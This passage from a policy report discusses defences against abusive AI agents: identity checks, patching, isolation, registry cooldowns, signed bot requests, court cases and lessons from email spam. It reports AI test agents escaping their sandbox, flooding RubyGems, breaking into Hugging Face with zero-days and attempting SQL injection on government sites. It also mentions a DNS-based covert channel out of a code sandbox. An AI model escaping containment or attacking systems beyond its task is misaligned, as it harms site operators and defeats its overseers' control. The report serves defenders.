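Two other proposals apply to services that the public uses directly.

Under default deny for automated traffic, the site, or more often its delivery network, would admit only programs on an approved list. An agent probing thousands of shops for weaknesses would then have to get onto the list or pass as a human visitor. Cloudflare has applied this policy to AI crawlers since before the 2026 attacks. It has a commercial interest in the approach, because sites and the operators of automated programs both come to depend on a company that decides which programs may visit a large part of the web. However, agents can use an ordinary browser, and the list is little help against a program that looks like a person.

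Verified accounts would not restrict reading, but a newcomer would have to give a phone number, a payment card or an identity document before publishing a package or running code on the service's machines. If RubyGems had required a different identity document for each account, the agents would have needed another one to return after each ban. Verification fits what happened in 2026 better than default deny does, because the agents did most of their damage by publishing and running code. Companies that sell identity checks would also profit from it. One of them, VOVE ID, argues in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* that know-your-customer duties are spreading from finance to computing power and access to AI models.

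### Stolen and rented identities

The best objection to restricting access is that attackers can use other people's identities. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials. A criminal can rent a hijacked router to make their traffic appear to come from someone's home. An attacker who needs a cloud account can steal a password, forge a document or pay somebody to sign up. Thieves can take identity documents from companies that check people's ages, then use them to pass other checks, so every new identity check risks creating another store of documents worth stealing. If serious attackers can get past the checks, the burden falls mainly on honest people.

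Defenders of checks can reply that making abuse harder is useful even if some attackers get through. This matters most for mass abuse that needs many accounts, such as the RubyGems flood. In RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to new machines, many agents could navigate cloud companies' sites but struggled with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, and newer agents are probably better at passing such checks.

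The reply is stronger for computing power than for ordinary accounts. A large open-weight model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while the malicious software WannaCry was under four megabytes. Hijacked cameras can send an attacker's traffic, but they can't run a model of that size. The attacker has to rent suitable machines or steal time on them, and a sudden jump in use can alert the cloud company. Some online marketplaces sell computing for cryptocurrency with few checks on buyers, but they have far fewer advanced chips than the big cloud companies. This defence doesn't cover smaller models that can run on a good laptop.

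Checks also help a company find an attacker's other accounts, because it can look for those that used the same card or document and close them together. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by Chinese state hackers, in which agents attacked about 30 targets. Detection took roughly ten days, after which Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the organisations affected. It could do this because the hackers were using its service, and it would have had no accounts to ban if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

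Being able to trace an attack to its source might be even more useful when the attack is an accident. If the maintainers had been able to trace the RubyGems accounts to OpenAI in May, they could have asked the company to stop that week.

But a cloud company can identify only its own customers. If a hacker pays an AI company for each use of its model, the cloud company may know only the AI company's name. The man behind the autumn campaign may have bought his use of models this way, in which case a check on cloud customers could have missed him. Catching him would require AI companies and their resellers, including those outside the United States, to check identities too. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Those attackers would then have to find computers to run the models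 on, so a check on cloud customers would offer another chance to catch them.

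## The case for repairing weaknesses and keeping access open

People who want to keep the internet open argue that AI agents mostly exploit kinds of weakness that security staff already know how to fix, so operators can stop most attacks without screening visitors. They also argue that barriers harm more people than the attacks do. These claims support each other because effective repairs would leave few attacks for barriers to prevent, and even imperfect repairs may be better than barriers that do a lot of damage.

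Hardly anyone opposes every restriction, and the usual repairs include some, such as closing services that should never have been public and limiting what each account may do.

### How old the weaknesses are

The attempts on government websites are the clearest evidence for the first claim. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four southern states. They added "OR 1=1" to one request, a basic SQL injection that puts part of a database command into a field meant for data. Since 1=1 is always true, a badly built site might have returned every record. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its services.

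In Canada, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to the national archives' search service. Thirteen of those requests carried attacks, which apparently also failed.

Jack Cable, who co-wrote the report and co-founded the security company Corridor, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary" in an interview for *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026). He said AI models largely exploit kinds of weakness that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent. Sabin lists equally familiar remedies: closing exposed services, replacing leaked passwords and keys, installing patches and limiting access.

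Cable also found it "quite concerning" that agents were doing this at all. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. Michael Morgenstern, a security consultant, told Sabin that none of the attacks were new, but that one person with AI could now run them at scale. A small site with a forgotten password used to have a decent chance of never being found. That chance is shrinking, which makes repairing such weaknesses more valuable.

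The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test of the case for repairing weaknesses. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center post for security staff, says the techniques were ordinary but the autonomy was unusual. It recommends isolating whatever runs code, using credentials that expire quickly, and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

But the diary also says that the agents used zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't patched. A company that had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable. According to OpenAI (2026), its agents found one zero-day in Artifactory, the package store they used to reach the internet. The agents then combined stolen credentials with further zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers, without seeing the source code. Willison (2026) called the attack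 "very sophisticated".

The individual flaws at Hugging Face were new, but security staff have worried for decades about uploaded files that can make a server run a program. An operator can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but it can arrange its machines so that an attacker who exploits a flaw of a familiar type gains very little. This still counts as repair, but it takes much more work than installing updates.

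The diary is less convincing when it offers reassurance based on tests in which the strongest models solved only 10–20% of hacking tasks. Together, models have now solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, one of those tests.

Some of the most useful repairs are at the AI companies. Computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that security in their test environments was "extremely lax". The experts cited in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed preventable weaknesses there.

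### Isolating uploads

Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that a service that processes strangers' data is in effect running strangers' code, and needs the same controls as a service that tests code. A well-run code-testing service expects some programs to be hostile, and can run each one on a temporary machine that holds no valuable credentials and has no access to the company's other systems. On such a machine, the malicious dataset at Hugging Face could still have run its program, but the program would have had little to steal and no way to reach other systems.

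Isolation can fail, as it did when the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. The Storm Center diary gives a second example from earlier in 2026. ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but still let programs look up internet addresses. Researchers at the security company Check Point showed that they could use those look-ups to send hidden messages in and out. They reported the problem privately to OpenAI, which fixed it on 20 February.

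Hugging Face also has more to isolate than most companies. Martin Alderson, a commentator quoted in Willison (2026), says it runs untrusted models and code through more interfaces than he can count. Hugging Face can't remove all of these interfaces, because running other people's models is a large part of its purpose.

### Credentials that expire

A password or token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a public dataset a month later. In 2026, agents repeatedly used tokens that people had left in public, so shorter lifetimes would probably have blocked some of that activity.

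Short-lived credentials do much less against an attacker who is already inside. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level control within 13 hours, so a credential that lasted a day would have given them enough time. Even with a one-hour limit, an agent that controls a machine can often take the next credential when it arrives. The diary therefore pairs short lifetimes with narrow permissions, which limit the damage from a stolen credential, for example by allowing it to read only one folder.

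### Waiting before installing new code

When criminals take over a programmer's account, they can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and other people's software may install it almost immediately. A waiting period, called a cooldown, makes the installing tool ignore any version published less than a chosen number of days ago. This gives security scanners, registry staff and the package's real owner time to detect and remove the bad version.

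Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* reports that the main package tools for Ruby, JavaScript and Python all added an option to delay installing new releases within about half a year, after self-spreading malicious programs had begun compromising hundreds of packages a week. The option was off by default, so it protected only programmers who turned it on. GitHub, the code-sharing site, has gone further by making a three-day wait the default in its tool for proposing package updates. According to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, GitHub chose three days because most of these attacks are over by then.

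Scanners can inspect a package before anyone installs it, so bad versions can still be discovered even if everybody waits. A more serious problem is malicious code hidden well enough to stay undetected until the wait is over.

Waiting can also delay an urgent security fix. In June, hackers were attacking Serv-U, a file-sharing product from SolarWinds, a day after the company released a patch. GitHub exempts security updates from its three-day wait for this reason. Programmers using the other tools may have to override the wait themselves.

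### Closing old releases

A release on PyPI, the Python registry, is a set of files for different kinds of computer, and the installer picks the best fit. Until July 2026, a project could add files to a release indefinitely, according to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers. Someone with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. The victims would have included programmers who stick to one old version as a precaution.

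PyPI now rejects new files for any release older than 14 days. In *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), PyPI says it knows of no attacker who had added files to an old release, and that this was only because attackers hadn't noticed they could.

The rule causes little disruption, and PyPI checked who would be affected before introducing it. In about a year, 1,295 projects had added a file after the 14-day mark, so the developers expected two or three projects a day to get the new error message. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had used a late file to add support for the latest version of Python. These projects can publish a new version instead. One programmer complained that the rule had broken a nightly test on PyPI's practice site.

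Thieves can also publish a new version with a stolen token. The 14-day rule does nothing about that, but programmers who have turned on a waiting period won't install the new version straight away.

### Publishing without a stored password

Many projects publish through an automated workflow, a script that builds the package on a company's servers and sends it to the registry. The script used to need a permanent token, which somebody could copy. With trusted publishing, the project registers its workflow with the registry in advance. Each time the workflow publishes, the company running it confirms the workflow's identity and the registry issues a temporary key, so the programmer has no permanent token to leak.

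An attacker who controls the workflow can still get a key the same way the owner does. PyPI warns that thieves may compromise workflows as well as tokens, and gives the example of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, that attackers compromised in March 2026. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that both projects' workflows had fetched using a reference that could later point to different code.

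None of these five repairs would have stopped the flood of junk at RubyGems. A registry facing that kind of abuse has to judge newcomers somehow, but some methods are cruder than others. For a time, PyPI refused addresses from Outlook and Hotmail, two of the most common email services. It has since improved its checks on the reputation of email addresses, so it can reject disposable ones and accept Outlook and Hotmail again.

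### What barriers break

The case for keeping access open predates the 2026 attacks. Mike Masnick made it in Techdirt in September 2025, when the debate was about AI companies copying websites to train their models. He thought it reasonable for some sites to block bulk copying, but he objected to blocking a tool that fetches one page because a person asked for it.

Masnick's main example was a dispute between Cloudflare and the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all crawlers, then asked Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare called this evasion. Masnick replied that on an open web, a person who points a tool at a public page should get the page. He uses an AI editing tool to check his articles against their sources, and the tool won't open pages from the *New York Times* or NBC News, apparently because of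 publishers' lawsuits. He argued that if sites may block any software people use to read a page, they could also block the programs that read pages aloud to people with poor sight.

Masnick also expected the barriers to help the companies they were aimed at, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for licences that researchers and small businesses can't afford. He didn't expect small publishers to earn much from the payments. He thought even Techdirt's archive of more than 80,000 articles was probably worth very little to an AI company.

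Several readers objected that site owners pay for the traffic and that heavy crawling can knock a small site offline. EFF, which shares most of Masnick's view, concedes this. Another reader complained that grandparents could no longer use a news site because it had mistaken them for bots.

Masnick was considering barriers meant to stop unpaid copying. An operator who fears a break-in has a better reason to put up a barrier, but the side effects are much the same, because a block shuts out a researcher's crawler whatever the operator's motive.

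In July 2026 EFF defended crawlers that don't disclose who runs them. New York's legislature had passed a bill against them, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) gives the example of The Markup, a news organisation whose crawlers posed as ordinary Firefox browsers so that its reporters could see how Amazon ranked its own brands for shoppers. If the crawlers had identified themselves, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them different results. EFF says sites do block their critics, and that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers studying misinformation there.

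EFF says security researchers also need anonymous crawling. The 2026 investigations show how open records help people find attacks. Cable and colleagues found the attempts on government sites partly through the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Other investigators traced the RubyGems flood through packages in the public registry. If those records had been closed to strangers, OpenAI's connection to the flood might never have become public.

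The agents also sent requests to the government sites through Arquivo.pt, a web archive that lets people ask for a page to be saved. The archive could have prevented this by accepting requests only from approved users, but that would have made it harder for people to save a page before it disappears.

The claim that barriers harm more people than attacks do is unproven, because nobody has counted both. The cases so far fit it fairly well. The attacks on open platforms are not known to have done lasting damage to many ordinary users, while the closure at RubyGems kept out every newcomer for four days. But a few months of cases is not enough to judge the risk of rare disasters. If an attacker tampered with one package that millions of people install, the harm could easily exceed that of years of sign-up forms.

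The case for keeping access open is more convincing for reading than for publishing or running code. Blocking unknown readers affects a great many people and would have prevented little of the damage in 2026.

### Who has time to do the repairs

Repairs take staff time, and many operators have little to spare. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure after the July break-in because its staff couldn't tell the agents' leftover test code from real malware. A volunteer registry would struggle to do the same. RubyGems took until July to fix a sign-in fault that agents had tried to exploit in May.

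Even a small change can take years. Python developers first discussed closing old releases in January 2024. The idea stalled because some projects relied on the old behaviour, and it revived only after the attacks of March 2026. The rule took effect that July. Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler, whose work has outside funding, did much to get it adopted.

But once PyPI made the change, it protected every project on the registry without any work by maintainers. Small operators may never read a security bulletin, so repairs by registries, hosting companies and software makers are the most realistic way to help them.

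The other hope is that AI will do much of the work. OpenAI argues that models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and fix them "at machine speed". There is good evidence that AI can help find them. Risky Bulletin reports that the AI security company depthfirst found 21 bugs in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, for about $1,000. Some were in code two decades old. That is under $50 a bug, roughly what the criminal campaign of autumn 2026 paid in model costs for each successful break-in. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest defenders aren't being priced out.

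At Hugging Face, AI also analysed the agents' actions in hours instead of the usual days.

The Artifactory flaws are the best example of AI-assisted repair. On 21 July OpenAI was still working on a patch with JFrog, the company that makes the software. By 28 July JFrog had released a version whose notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, some of which OpenAI's models had found while the company was reviewing the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed the fix for the flaw the agents used to escape. The repair was fast, but both companies have security staff and had been publicly embarrassed by the incident.

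After a bug is found, a maintainer still has to check the report, write a fix and test it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. Twenty-one bug reports in one week could be a burden for a volunteer. None of these cases shows AI shortening the time that small sites take to install a patch, and the attacks on Serv-U began within a day. A village history society whose volunteer looks after the website on Sundays would often install the patch too late. Automatic updates would help it more than another tool for finding bugs, provided that any waiting period for updates exempts security fixes.

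## The case for admitting agents that identify themselves

A third group thinks the internet doesn't have to be either open or closed. In their view, a site should treat an agent that shows whom it acts for much as it would treat that person, and should limit or ban agents for what they do. Someone could still book trains through an agent, but an agent that probed the booking site for weaknesses would lose access. The idea appeals to people who dislike both the flood of junk at RubyGems and the four-day closure that followed.

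### Sending an agent in your place

Pattison and colleagues defend three principles. The first is delegation: if you may use a service yourself, you may normally send an agent to use it for you, and the site needs a good reason to refuse. This gives the agent no right of its own. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them, because a hospital that ignores the relative is overriding the patient.

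Sites do stop people lending a subscription to a neighbour. Pattison and colleagues reply that the neighbour might otherwise have bought one, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. This reply alone doesn't account for the company behind the agent, which earns money from it and may want to keep the pages it reads. They answer that an agent which gathers training data for its maker while doing a task for you has exceeded what you authorised, so the principle no longer protects it. That seems right, but a site can't see what happens to a page after sending it.

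Bandara and colleagues start from a similar idea, which they call the agent-as-human-proxy principle: an agent gets the access its user would have and takes on the same obligations. If you need a subscription to read an article, so does your agent. They argue that open access always relied on unstated assumptions that each visitor was one individual, reading at human speed for personal use and answerable for their behaviour. Agents break some of these assumptions, so the proposal is to restore them with rate limits and a label on each request that gives the agent's identity, the person it represents and its purpose.

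The speed at which agents request pages is a real problem. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Equal access can't sensibly mean unlimited free pages, and both papers allow limits that reflect a site's costs.

The second principle, transparency, applies to both agents and sites. Agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, because otherwise a site can't distinguish an agent acting for a user from a scraper using somebody's password. Sites should disclose which agents they block and why. If a site secretly serves your agent a worse page, you may blame the agent, and you won't know to use another site.

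Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a site may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk. The restriction must address that risk and do no more harm than good, and there must be no milder measure that would work as well. Fraud, server load and other people's privacy are acceptable grounds, but protecting a site's own agent from competition is not. Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue, which some publishers depend on, isn't acceptable either, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

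Closing registration at RubyGems would probably pass this test, because the agents needed new accounts, the maintainers had few milder options ready that day, and the closure was short. Permanently requiring a passport from every new user would be much harder to defend unless tighter limits on sign-ups had already failed.

In a milder case, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones in March 2026. Volunteers noticed it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues do not object to the ban, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review articles.

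The test gets harder to apply when a site operator wants to restrict a whole class of agents. Pattison and colleagues count as evidence of risk both past incidents and safety tests that show how harm could happen, but the evidence has to concern the class being restricted. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which is a good reason to restrict agents running in laboratory test environments but not to restrict shopping assistants. A site operator who can't tell the two apart will be tempted to restrict both.

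### Amazon against Perplexity

American courts are considering whether a user may send an agent into a site that forbids it. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating it, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

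Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred its agents from Amazon and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. She relied on an earlier case in which a company kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. On that reasoning, a user's permission isn't enough once the site has refused. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

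On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. It held that when someone gives Perplexity's agent a task on Amazon, the user is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The ruling comes close to the delegation principle because it treats the agent as the user's tool.

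The ruling is narrower than it may sound. No appeals court had faced the question before, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the judges decided it on the facts in front of them. They were also ruling on a temporary order, and sent the case back to the lower court. They found that the agent's maker probably hadn't committed hacking, but they did not rule that a site must let the agent in. Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, after the ruling, in September.

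Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to the lower court, where it now says Perplexity told the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. That could matter a good deal, because the ruling depends on how the assistant works and who really controls it. There is no report of a final judgment.

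### Signing a request

A site that wants to treat agents differently first has to recognise them. Any program can use the name ChatGPT-User. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but buying a dedicated block is expensive, and a rented address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers.

Engineers at Cloudflare and Google propose digital signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft of Web Bot Auth, the IETF's scheme for identifying bots. It uses two matching keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures, and its owner keeps it secret. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't make one. A signed request works like this:

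1. The agent's operator creates the two keys.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the private key. The signed part includes the name of the site, the address of the directory and an expiry time.
4. The site, or its delivery network, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
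5. If the signature is valid, the site can link the request to that directory. It then decides whether to admit, slow down or refuse the agent.

The site and the operator need no earlier agreement, and a hobbyist with a web address can take part.

A valid signature proves only that whoever signed the request holds a key published at a given web address. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An attacker could buy a web address for a few dollars, sign every request correctly and move to a new address after a ban. The scheme isn't designed to stop this, because its purpose is to help honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

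Someone who intercepts a signed request can also reuse its signature until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. If the signature covers only the site's name, the thief can use it for any page on that site. An operator whose private key leaks can remove the matching public key from the directory, but sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory.

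The draft doesn't identify the agent's user either, and it warns against tying a key to one person because sites could use the key to track that person. So it satisfies only part of the delegation principle. A site learns which service sent the agent, but has to trust the service's claim that a user asked for the page.

An agent can currently lose access by identifying itself. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, popular sites refused a self-declared AI agent far more often than an unknown bot, and proving its identity only restored the agent's access to roughly the unknown bot's level. Operators would have more reason to prove their agents' identity if doing so brought an extra benefit, such as a higher rate limit.

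### Proving that a person is behind the agent

The operator of a service that lets strangers publish may care less about which software is visiting than about whether a real person is responsible for it. A personhood credential would prove that without giving the person's name.

You would first show an issuer, perhaps a government office, that you are a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The issuer would sign one for you to keep on your phone. When a site asked for proof, the phone would prove that it holds a valid credential without sending the credential, and the site would check the proof with the issuer's public key. In many designs the phone also gives each site a different pseudonym, which stays the same on every visit. A package registry could then ban you permanently without learning your name, and it couldn't compare records with a dating site to find out that you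 use both.

An agent could carry a similar proof. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites you could visit anonymously, your agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without revealing who. SpruceID, which sells identity technology, also argues in *Who Sent This Agent?* for holding the people behind agents accountable without creating a new system of surveillance.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that an agent's instructions can reveal much more private information than a list of the sites someone visited. They might show that you want a cheap flight to a job interview, that the flight has to suit a medical condition, and that your employer mustn't find out. If every service can link an agent to the same person, somebody may be able to piece all this together. Bandara and colleagues want each request to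 carry a label naming the person the agent represents, which would make that easier unless the label used a pseudonym.

A personhood credential shows that an issuer once checked a real person and that the current holder can use the credential. Like any other proof of identity, it can be stolen or sold. But it would hinder mass account creation about as well as a passport check, and the registry wouldn't have to store any passports. People without the documents an issuer requires would still have trouble getting access.

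### Proving that the visitor is an agent

Some services now want to admit agents but keep out simpler programs. A script can submit junk thousands of times at almost no cost, while an agent's operator has to pay for a language model to read and respond. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes checking that a language model is involved, roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse.

They tried two methods. In one, the service keeps a private collection of story templates. It fills a template with random names and values to produce a report of about 800 words, asks a question about it, and computes the correct answer from the values it chose. A language model can work out the answer by reading the report, while a simple script tends to fail. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens, the chunks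 of text AI companies charge by, and typically took between one and six seconds.

The other method is to analyze how a visitor behaves. Xu and Li recorded twelve people, several scripts and several agents using a test shopping site, then trained four classifiers on features such as timing and scrolling. The classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average and never mistook a person for a program. But the test contained only 24 visits by people, all recruited from one institute, so the error rate on the open web could be much higher.

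Malicious agents can also pass this test. The agents that attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face would have answered the questions easily. As Xu and Li acknowledge, an attacker can also use a model once to get in, then run a cheap script. Asking questions more often would make that harder, but honest agents would have to pay to answer each extra one. The method might protect a service from floods of scripted junk, but the service can't use it to judge whether an agent is safe to admit.

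### What a name leaves out

Critics make the same complaint about identification in general. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, accepts that the new systems will identify who is visiting a site, but says site owners still won't know "whether to open the door". Flanagan likewise notes that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether a site should allow it.

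Supporters mostly agree, but reply that identity lets a site track an agent's conduct. If the same agent returns under the same name, the site can give it more freedom after a month of good behaviour or ban it after an attack. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* describes a somewhat similar system already in use, in which a bot has to identify itself honestly and behave well to be verified, and Cloudflare removes bots that break its rules.

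Conduct-based rules work better against nuisances than against break-ins. A site can tolerate a few hundred excess requests before it reacts, but one successful break-in may be enough to lose its customers' data. The rules therefore have to limit what a newcomer can do before it has any record, for instance by letting it read pages but making it wait before it can publish, which would also delay honest newcomers.

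The 2026 attacks raise a problem for admitting agents that identify themselves. The agents belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies, which any sensible list of trusted operators would have included in April 2026. Its test agents also would not necessarily have signed their requests. The requests they sent through RubyDoc.info, for instance, came from that site's machines.

Removing a company like OpenAI from the list afterwards would also affect everyone who uses ChatGPT to look something up. Meunier and Major recommend that an operator use separate keys and directories for agents it wants to distinguish. A site could then block a laboratory's experiments and still admit its public assistant, if the laboratory had labelled the experiments and kept them from escaping.

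A similar difficulty arises when one service runs agents for thousands of people. The service signs the requests, so an attacker who uses it benefits from the same reputation as its other users. Cloudflare admits that a site may trust such a service without trusting each of its users, and is experimenting with passing on information about the user behind a request. That would let a site ban one person instead of the whole service. It could also create the kind of trail that worries Flanagan, unless the information is a pseudonym that differs from site to site.

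Pattison and colleagues don't claim to have solved these problems, and say they defend only agents that stay within what their users authorised. The agents at RubyGems plainly violated that standard, but setting a standard doesn't prevent agents from ignoring it.

### Who decides which agents to trust

Most site owners will use somebody else's list rather than study thousands of directory addresses themselves, and whoever keeps that list will have a lot of power over who can use the web. Agent Community describes Cloudflare's approval scheme as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

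Cloudflare decides whether a bot meets its current conditions, which are honest identification and good behaviour. A developer applies through an online form, and if Cloudflare rejects the application, the dashboard doesn't show the reason, so the developer has to ask the support team. A large AI company can presumably contact someone at Cloudflare directly. A student who runs an open-weight model at home can create a key in minutes and sign every request correctly, but few sites have any reason to trust the student's name.

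Meunier and Major try to protect people in this position. They write that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a program or is hiding anything, and that their scheme gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they can't enforce this, and if most respectable bots come to sign their requests, a site under attack may well refuse unsigned ones.

Supporters can point out that Web Bot Auth doesn't require a single list. A signature works with any list or none, so a library association could publish its own list of research crawlers, and a site could combine it with Cloudflare's. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) argues for an open naming system for agents, modelled on the one that lets anybody register a web address and be found by any browser. He mainly worries that AI companies will steer customers towards businesses that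 pay them. He is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and might hope to sell names for agents too.

History suggests that open standards don't prevent concentration by themselves. In 2005 a system called OpenID let people log in to websites with their own web address, without a big company to vouch for them. Almost nobody used it, because typing an address was too much trouble, according to the OpenID Foundation's *How we got here*. Three or four companies now vouch for most people's logins on consumer sites. Agents can supply an address automatically, which removes one obstacle. But site owners still have to decide which addresses to trust, and the easiest way will often be to leave the decision to the delivery network.

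Pattison and colleagues would use the law to limit that power. They argue that a platform that sells subscriptions while blocking its customers' agents without telling them may already be deceiving consumers under US law, and they want legislation that makes platforms disclose their restrictions. They consider the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026, close to their proposals. With disclosure, the student would at least know which sites had refused the agent and why.

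## Do restrictions stop abuse, and do they last? Evidence from email spam

Spammers have used automation to abuse email since the mid-1990s. Mail operators have responded with many of the restrictions now proposed for AI agents, including blocklists and signatures. Engineers have also proposed a small charge per message. The defences that operators adopted keep nearly all spam out of inboxes, but they haven't stopped spammers from sending it. Operators have rarely withdrawn a defence after adopting it.

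Email began with few restrictions. Anyone could connect a mail server to the internet and send mail to any other server. Until the 1990s, many servers also relayed messages from strangers to third parties. Spammers used these open relays to send mail through other people's machines. Administrators closed many relays, and other servers began refusing mail from those that stayed open.

### How the defences work

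A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. The receiving server looks up the sender's address and can refuse a message without reading it. In 2008 one such list, the Composite Blocking List, held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time, collected from mail sent to decoy mailboxes.

Blocklists can catch spam-sending computers quickly. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Of the computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one blocklist at some point. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the other listed computers appeared within an hour and a half.

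Spammers responded by sending from computers that weren't yet on a list. Kanich and colleagues say that this drove the creation of large botnets. The lists protected mail servers, but they also gave criminals a reason to hijack other people's computers. Some lists hurt honest senders on purpose. One called SPEWS listed wide blocks of addresses around a spammer to pressure the spammer's internet provider. Its operators were anonymous, and it had no formal appeal process.

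The next defence blocks spam as it leaves the sender's network. Mail servers pass messages to one another through a numbered channel called port 25. Most people don't need it, because their mail program logs in to their email provider's server, usually through a different port. An internet provider can therefore block outgoing connections on port 25 without most customers noticing, and many cloud companies do so by default. Storm's software tested the port on each newly hijacked computer. A computer that failed the test sent no spam, but Storm's controllers could still use it to flood websites with traffic. The block also stops honest people from running a mail server at home.

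Content filters examine the message itself and learn partly from users. When many people mark a message as spam, they help the filter recognise similar ones, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Spammers responded by varying each message slightly and sending more of them.

Kanich and colleagues tested filters by adding their own mailboxes to Storm's delivery lists. Of every 100,000 messages in the pharmacy campaign, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through 131. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, and they don't measure how much legitimate mail the filters wrongly blocked.

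Other defences check whether a message comes from the domain it names, such as a bank's web address. With SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a public key that the owner publishes. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers whether to deliver a message that fails these checks, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

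These checks make it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can still buy a new domain and sign every email correctly. An attacker could do the same under Web Bot Auth, the signature scheme for agents.

In 2024 Google and Yahoo made authentication compulsory for bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone sending its users about 5,000 messages a day. Many more domains then published a DMARC record, according to *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026). But the rules required only that a record exist. In July 2026, 46.9% of the domains with a record asked receivers to quarantine or reject all messages that fail authentication, and that share had fallen slightly over the previous month. In the most common record, which 58,064 domains had published word for word, the owners ask receivers to do nothing. Berezin works for a marketing company with an interest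 in rules for bulk senders, but anyone can check these records.

### How much spam is left

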